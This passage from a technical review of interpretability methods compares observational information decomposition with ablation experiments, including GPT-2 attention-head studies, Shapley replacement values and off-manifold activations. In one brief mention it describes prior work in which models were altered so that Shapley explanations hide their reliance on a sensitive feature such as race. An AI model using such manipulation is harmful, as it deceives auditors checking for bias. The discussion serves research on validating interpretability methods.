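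Activations often have no natural limits, which creates another problem. If the output is three times a unit's activation, MACE grows without limit as the researcher tries larger values. A uniform distribution also needs limits. Restricting a single unit to values seen in recordings solves this, but setting two units independently can still create combinations that never occur, such as the two hidden neurons being active together.

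Aghilar and colleagues argue that this isn't an error, since they set out to measure the network's response to unusual combinations too. That makes the quantity well defined. But for a researcher who wants to know how the network produces its usual output, some of the synergy may come from situations that never occur.

### Can an observational decomposition be causal?

Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues justify their observational "causalities" by arguing that information only travels forward in time. They accept that changing a cause should change its effect, but point out that nobody can intervene on the 2008 stock market and that experiments on living brains or the climate can be unethical. Interventions also risk forcing a system into an unnatural state, and it may be unclear which one to choose. Their applications include turbulent flows, where they study how energy moves from large eddies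 to small ones.

Jansma objects that the joint probabilities of the variables alone can't determine what an intervention would do. Researchers also need to know the causal structure or carry out the intervention. He uses ordinary probabilities for logic gates with independent inputs, so he doesn't require an experiment in every case.

Jansma's second objection is that Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues leave out some kinds of redundancy. They include redundancy between individual variables but not between groups, such as information available either from A alone or from B and C together. This gives them 11 parts for three sources instead of 18, and 26 for four sources instead of 166, which they regard as an advantage. Jansma argues that, because their parts must still add up to the total, the missing kinds of redundancy get mixed in with the other parts. In his cellular automata, some of the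 missing parts were clearly above zero.

The first objection is the more serious one for neural networks, and two of Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues' test cases illustrate it. In one, two identical variables influence a third, and the method correctly reports redundant causality from both. But it would report the same if only one of them had any influence, because the recordings would be identical. In the other, a common cause drives two variables, and the method identifies the links correctly, but this common cause was recorded, unlike the one behind the delayed coin tosses earlier.

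Most of the reasons for avoiding interventions don't apply to a trained network. A researcher can overwrite an activation, rerun the same input and restore the original value, which takes little compute and harms no one. The concern about unnatural states still applies, because the replacement values can push the network into states that no real input would produce.

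## Do interventions confirm what observation suggested?

A decomposition of recordings may suggest that two units back each other up or work only in combination. A researcher can check this by ablating the units and measuring how much the network's performance falls.

### What ablation should show

If either of two redundant units can do the job, removing one should do little damage and removing both should do a lot. If a job needs two synergistic units, removing either should do most of the damage, and removing the other as well should add little.

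*Partial Information Decomposition*, a page from the interpretability project Mechanistic Validity, interprets redundancy between attention heads as a backup and synergy as a joint computation. It predicts "superadditive" ablation effects for synergistic pairs, meaning that removing both heads does more damage than the two separate removals added together. But removal has this effect on redundant pairs, where removing either head alone loses no performance and removing both loses all of it. If a synergistic pair loses all of its performance when either head is removed, the separate losses add up to 200%, while the joint loss can't exceed 100%. The prediction does hold for synergistic pairs when a researcher removes both heads and then restores them, because restoring both recovers more performance than the two separate restorations added together.

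Neither prediction follows from the observational parts alone. The four networks where A and B copied the same input bit all had 1 bit of redundancy. But removing A alone destroys the output if Y = A, and removing both units has no effect on it if the output bypasses them. The synergy prediction fails for the two noisy copies described earlier, which had 0.211 bits of synergy about an output that neither affected.

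Even when one unit is a true backup for another, the result of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the removed unit. Suppose the output is A OR B and both units copy the same bit. Setting A to 0 leaves the output correct, because B still provides the bit. Setting A to 1 fixes the output at 1 for every input, so this ablation would miss that B is a backup for A.

### Pruning edges in small networks

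In an early study, *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) directly tested whether the connections that carry the most information are also the ones where interventions have the largest effect. The question matters in neuroscience because researchers can record many brain regions but stimulate only a few. The team used small artificial neural networks as a substitute for brains.

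They tracked information about two variables: the correct label and a protected attribute, such as a person's sex. For either variable, M, they defined the information flow of a neuron A as:

flow(A) = max over groups G of I(M;A|G)

G can be any group of other neurons in the same layer, including the empty group. If the layer has only one other neuron, B, the flow is the larger of I(M;A) and I(M;A|B). In the decomposition with M as the target, this equals U_A + max(R, S). A large flow can come from unique information, redundancy or synergy, so the study couldn't test the separate predictions for redundant and synergistic pairs.

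Venkatesh and colleagues calculated the flow on a connection by multiplying the neuron's flow by the size of the connection's weight. They then pruned one connection at a time by setting its weight to zero, and measured the change in accuracy and in bias, meaning how much the output revealed about the protected attribute. The table gives the correlation between flow and this change for each layer of connections, in order. The MNIST row starts at the second layer because they left out the connections from the input to save computation. Negative values mean that pruning connections with more flow caused larger drops.

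| Data and network | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, one hidden layer | −0.35, −0.20 | −0.47, −0.03 |
| Census incomes, one hidden layer | −0.77, −0.11 | −0.52, −0.18 |
| Census incomes, two hidden layers | −0.57, −0.51, −0.04 | −0.62, −0.48, −0.10 |
| MNIST digits, five hidden layers | −0.12, −0.19, −0.11, −0.02, 0.03 | −0.04, −0.09, −0.04, 0.03, 0.12 |

At best, flow accounted for about 59% of the variation in damage (the square of the 0.77 correlation). In the MNIST networks it accounted for less than 4% in all five layers in the table, even though the networks had only six neurons per hidden layer. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that pruning one connection rarely matters in a larger network. They attribute the weak results in the last layer to having two output neurons encode the same yes-or-no answer, since pruning one connection affects only one of them.

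Part of the correlation may come from the weights. A connection with a large weight has a large flow by definition, and pruning it also removes more of the next neuron's input, whatever information it carries. Comparing flow with weight alone would show how much the information adds to the correlation.

Flow was more useful for choosing several connections at once. In the synthetic task, gradually weakening the connections with the most bias flow relative to accuracy flow cut bias by almost 10 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. On the census data, choosing connections at random gave a worse trade-off between bias and accuracy than choosing them by flow.

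Venkatesh and colleagues didn't expect information flow to guarantee the effect of an intervention, because a neuron with no information about a variable can still control whether information about it reaches the output. Suppose M is 0 or 1, W is independent of M, and the next neuron computes max(0, M + W). When W is 0, the neuron outputs M. When W is below −1, it outputs 0. W carries no information flow about M, but pruning W sets it to 0, so the neuron always outputs M.

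Zhang and colleagues and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues later ablated attention heads and also found that an observational ranking of the heads predicted the damage. Neither study showed that the ranking predicted damage independently of the heads' layers.

### Ten attention heads in GPT-2

Aghilar and colleagues applied Stochastic Hi-Fi, their decomposition based on interventions, to attention heads in GPT-2 small. The task is indirect object identification. Given "When Maria and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Maria", the name that appears only once. Earlier researchers had identified heads that take part in this behaviour and named them by their roles:

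- duplicate-token heads detect that a name has already appeared
- previous-token heads pass on information about the token before
- induction heads use that information to detect the repetition by another route
- S-inhibition heads use the signal to steer later heads away from the repeated name
- name movers copy the remaining name to the output

Aghilar and colleagues chose ten heads: three name movers, four S-inhibition heads and one head from each of three other kinds. They ran the model with all 1,024 combinations of these heads switched on or off. To switch a head off, they replaced its output with its average output on 30 sentences without the repeated name. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds, using 30 prompts per seed.

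They scored each combination by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. A logit is the score a language model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, and raising the difference by 1 multiplies the odds of the correct name over the repeated one by about 2.7. As before, a pair's synergy is the most that one head's presence raises the gain from the other, and its redundancy is the most that one head's presence lowers that gain.

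| Roles of the two heads | Pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Previous-token and induction | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The last row fits what researchers already knew, since duplicate-token and induction heads detect the same repetition in different ways. Aghilar and colleagues also predicted that two name movers, or two S-inhibition heads, would be mainly redundant. They report that this prediction held, but their figures show more synergy than redundancy in both cases.

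Another figure conflicts with the table. The appendix gives 0.193 as the largest difference between synergy and redundancy for any pair, but the four pairs of induction and S-inhibition heads have an average difference of 0.380. A maximum can't be smaller than an average of some of the same values, so either at least one figure is wrong or the two were calculated differently.

In a second analysis with 26 heads, induction and S-inhibition heads again had much more synergy (0.475) than redundancy (0.045). For duplicate-token and induction heads, the difference between synergy and redundancy nearly disappeared, with averages of 0.198 and 0.244 over 12 pairs.

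The results for single heads are harder to interpret. Head 9.6, a name mover in layer 9, has a unique value of −1.214, so switching it on lowers the logit difference by that amount in at least one combination of heads. Aghilar and colleagues attribute this to its role as a backup, although they label it an ordinary name mover and label other heads as backups. Alternatively, a name mover may copy the wrong name when too few S-inhibition heads are switched on. That would also explain why two of the three name movers have a negative gain when each is the only one of the ten heads switched on.

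The unique value of head 9.6 was −1.061 with 26 heads, higher than with the original ten. An exact calculation on the same prompts couldn't have raised it, because the combinations of 26 heads include all those of the original ten. There are about 67 million combinations of 26 heads, so the second analysis presumably sampled them and missed the one that gives the lowest value.

Aghilar and colleagues also describe heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 as nearly invisible to ordinary activation patching, because each has a small or negative gain on its own. But they measured that gain by restoring one head while the other nine were off. Removing one head from the intact model is a different test and might show that the head matters.

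The experiment doesn't test whether observation and intervention agree, because it includes no observational decomposition of the same heads. A direct test would record each of the 45 pairs, decompose the information the recordings provide about the logit difference, and compare the parts with the damage from removing each head alone and both together while the other eight stay on. The 1,024 scores cover all these removals, but the published pair scores are extremes over many combinations and don't isolate them.

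### When one head feeds another

In this kind of analysis, "synergy" includes one unit passing on another's signal. Suppose A copies a fair input bit, B copies A, and the output copies B. With both units replaced by their average of 0.5, the output is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25. Restoring A alone doesn't reduce the error because B is still fixed at 0.5, and restoring B alone doesn't either because B then copies A's 0.5. Restoring both reduces the error to zero, so the pair has 0.25 of synergy and no redundancy.

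In the recordings, A, B and the output always match, so an observational decomposition finds the opposite, with 1 bit of redundancy and no synergy. Both results are correct for what they measure, because an observer can infer the output from either unit alone, but the signal has to pass through both.

The three rows of the table with almost no redundancy may be examples of this. Previous-token heads feed into induction heads, and duplicate-token and induction heads both feed into S-inhibition heads. The high synergy within each pair could therefore arise because the heads belong to the same chain, rather than because the model combines different contributions from each.

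A researcher can separate these explanations by ablating the earlier head while holding the later head's output at its value from the unablated run. If performance recovers, the earlier head matters only because it feeds the later one. If performance stays low, the earlier head also affects the output by another route.

### Image and text within one head

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) use "synergy" in yet another way. In *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, they studied why models that answer questions about images hallucinate, which here means giving plausible answers that don't match the image. Their sources are the image and the text that a single head receives, so "synergy" describes how one head combines its inputs, not how two heads work together.

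They first replaced each head's output with random noise that had the same mean and covariance, and measured how much the layer's output changed. They call heads with an unusually small effect "causally redundant". Redundant here means unimportant, whether or not another head provides the same information.

For the remaining heads, they compared the normal output with three others: one with the image masked by noise, one with the text masked and one with both masked. They measured the similarity, Sim, of two outputs on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that they point in unrelated directions. The synergy score is:

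score = 1 + Sim(both masked) − Sim(image masked) − Sim(text masked)

Three simple heads show what the score measures:

| Head | Sim, one input masked | Sim, both masked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds equal, unrelated contributions from image and text | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Needs both inputs to produce its usual output | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Produces its usual output from either input | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

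The score is positive when the inputs are needed together and negative when either is enough, much like S − R. Qin and colleagues state that it is "not the true synergy measure", and they classify heads mainly by separate image and text scores. They label a head visual or language if one input clearly dominates, and call the rest "synergy heads". All three heads in the table could get that last label, including the one for which image and text are interchangeable.

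Qin and colleagues found that hallucinations were associated with a shift in the balance between image and text contributions within the synergy heads. They rescaled these contributions to restore the balance and reported fewer hallucinations in several models. This is evidence that the balance matters, but the heads may not be synergistic in the usual sense.

### Choosing replacement values

The values that replace a unit's output determine what an ablation measures. If a head adds the same vector to every prompt, replacing its output with the average changes nothing, while replacing it with zero removes the vector. Using the average therefore tests whether the head's variation across prompts matters, while using zero tests whether its whole output does. In the GPT-2 experiment, the averages came from sentences with no repeated name, so the gains largely reflect what the heads add when a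 name repeats. Aghilar and colleagues tested other replacement values on artificial data but don't report doing so for GPT-2.

Researchers have debated a version of this choice for Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its input features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding that feature, taken over every possible order of adding the features. Features that haven't been added yet still need values. Conditional replacement draws values that occur in the data together with the values of the features already added. Marginal replacement, also called interventional, draws them from the whole dataset, regardless of the features already added.

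In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue for marginal replacement. In their main example, two binary features, X₁ and X₂, always match, and the model's output equals X₁. With no features known, the average output is 0.5. For an input where both features are 1, adding X₂ first under conditional replacement raises the average to 1, because X₁ is always 1 when X₂ is. Adding X₂ after X₁ changes nothing. X₂'s average gain is therefore 0.25, which is half of the total credit, even though the model ignores X₂. Under marginal replacement, X₂ gets zero credit.

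This is the same mistake as treating redundancy in recordings as a contribution. Janzing and colleagues trace it to confusing observation with intervention, as in the barometer example. They also point out that we don't need to know how the features influence one another in the outside world, because we are asking only how the program responds to its inputs.

One experiment compared the two approaches on linear models, taking the correct credit for a feature to be its coefficient times its distance from its average. Marginal replacement came closer to this value. But for a linear model, marginal replacement gives exactly this value when calculated without error, so the experiment can't settle which definition is better.

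The main objection to marginal replacement is that it creates impossible inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where the method can combine "never married" with "husband". There is no reason to expect sensible output from a model given such an input. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that tends to label any image with many random black pixels a dog. If a researcher replaces missing pixels with black ones, the explanation for a real photo of a dog will partly reflect that tendency.

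Someone could also hide a model's bias by exploiting its responses to unrealistic inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes earlier work by Slack and colleagues on models that relied entirely on a sensitive feature, such as race, for realistic inputs. Slack and colleagues changed only how the models responded to unrealistic inputs, and the feature then received no credit in the Shapley values. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) concludes that explanations should use conditional replacement and proposes ways to estimate it.

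Conditional replacement avoids impossible inputs, but it can't show which of two matching features a program reads, because that requires an input where they differ. Marginal replacement can produce such inputs, so it is better for this purpose, as long as the researcher doesn't assume that the program's response to strange inputs also explains its ordinary behaviour.

Janzing and colleagues treat the features as separate inputs to a program, but units inside a network can affect other units. Changing an early attention head, for example, also changes the heads that depend on it. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third approach that accounts for causal relationships between features and separates direct effects from indirect ones. Applied to heads, this could separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through later heads.

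### Activations that never occur naturally

Replacing only some of a network's activations can create a combination that no real input would produce, even if every replacement value is ordinary. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with two activations whose natural values fill a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of the point (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the circle. They prove that the same can happen with almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

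In experiments, three common kinds of intervention moved a network's activations away from their natural distribution. This is harmless if the next layer ignores the direction in which the activations moved, because its output stays the same. In other cases, the unusual activations can switch on a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, and the intervention may then produce the expected answer by the wrong mechanism.

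Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect when an intervention succeeds by activating an otherwise inactive pathway. They added hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each pathway stayed inactive on all the test prompts, so the models' normal answers didn't change, but an intervention could activate it. They could then turn the pathways off to find out which successful interventions had depended on them.

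The distance between the changed activations and the nearest natural ones failed as a warning sign that an intervention had worked through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen measured how often an intervention that succeeded through such a pathway was farther from natural activations than one that succeeded without it, where 50% is chance. On a pronoun task, the figure was between 21% and 46%, so the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations.

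Another test worked better. It repeated each intervention while keeping later neurons within the ranges they had in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much this restriction weakened the model's choice. The test ranked the interventions correctly 82% to 100% of the time when individual neurons in the hidden pathway left their natural range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the figure fell to between 39% and 70% in the three larger models. A further correction helped in some cases, but no version was reliable. This harder case is also more relevant to studies that switch groups of units on and off, because those interventions tend to create unusual combinations of ordinary values.

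Hidden pathways that researchers add on purpose don't show how common the problem is. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one method on a grammar task, but that method was designed to avoid the direction in which the model seemed to encode the answer. The low rate in GPT-2 is reassuring, but it doesn't directly validate the experiment by Aghilar and colleagues, because these checks can miss unusual combinations of neuron values and the interventions replaced a layer's running total instead of switching off attention heads.

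### Backups that appear only after damage

Even with realistic replacement values, ablating a single important unit can make it look unimportant if other units compensate for it. Venkatesh and colleagues saw signs of this in their synthetic task. When they gradually weakened the connections with the most accuracy flow relative to bias flow, accuracy held steady at first, while bias increased. They suggest that other connections, from neurons with more bias, took over.

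Redundancy may point to a backup that is already active in the recordings, but some backups become active only after damage. For example, suppose A copies a fair input bit, Z, a later unit computes B = max(0, Z − A), and the output is Y = A + B. In the undisturbed network, A equals Z, so B is always 0 and carries no information. The decomposition therefore gives A the whole bit as unique information and finds no redundancy.

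Setting A to 0 makes B equal to Z, and the output is still correct, although observation suggested that removing A would destroy it. Removing both units makes the output 0 every time. B is therefore a perfect backup for A, even though their redundancy is zero.

The researcher can find out what A contributes in the undisturbed network by setting A to 0 while holding B at its recorded value of 0. The output is then always 0, which shows that the bit normally comes from A. The ordinary ablation instead tests whether the network can work without A.

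Compensation could also have affected the ten-head experiment. The larger set of 26 heads includes six backup name movers, none of which were among the original ten. These backups therefore stayed on in all 1,024 combinations and could have made up for some of the effect of turning off the name movers.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists multiple circuits for the same behaviour among the main risks of intervention experiments. It recommends combining several kinds of intervention and checking the effect on new examples. Removing units in pairs finds some backups that single ablations miss, but a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs to test. Removing pairs also isn't enough if three heads can each do the same job, because one that works always remains.
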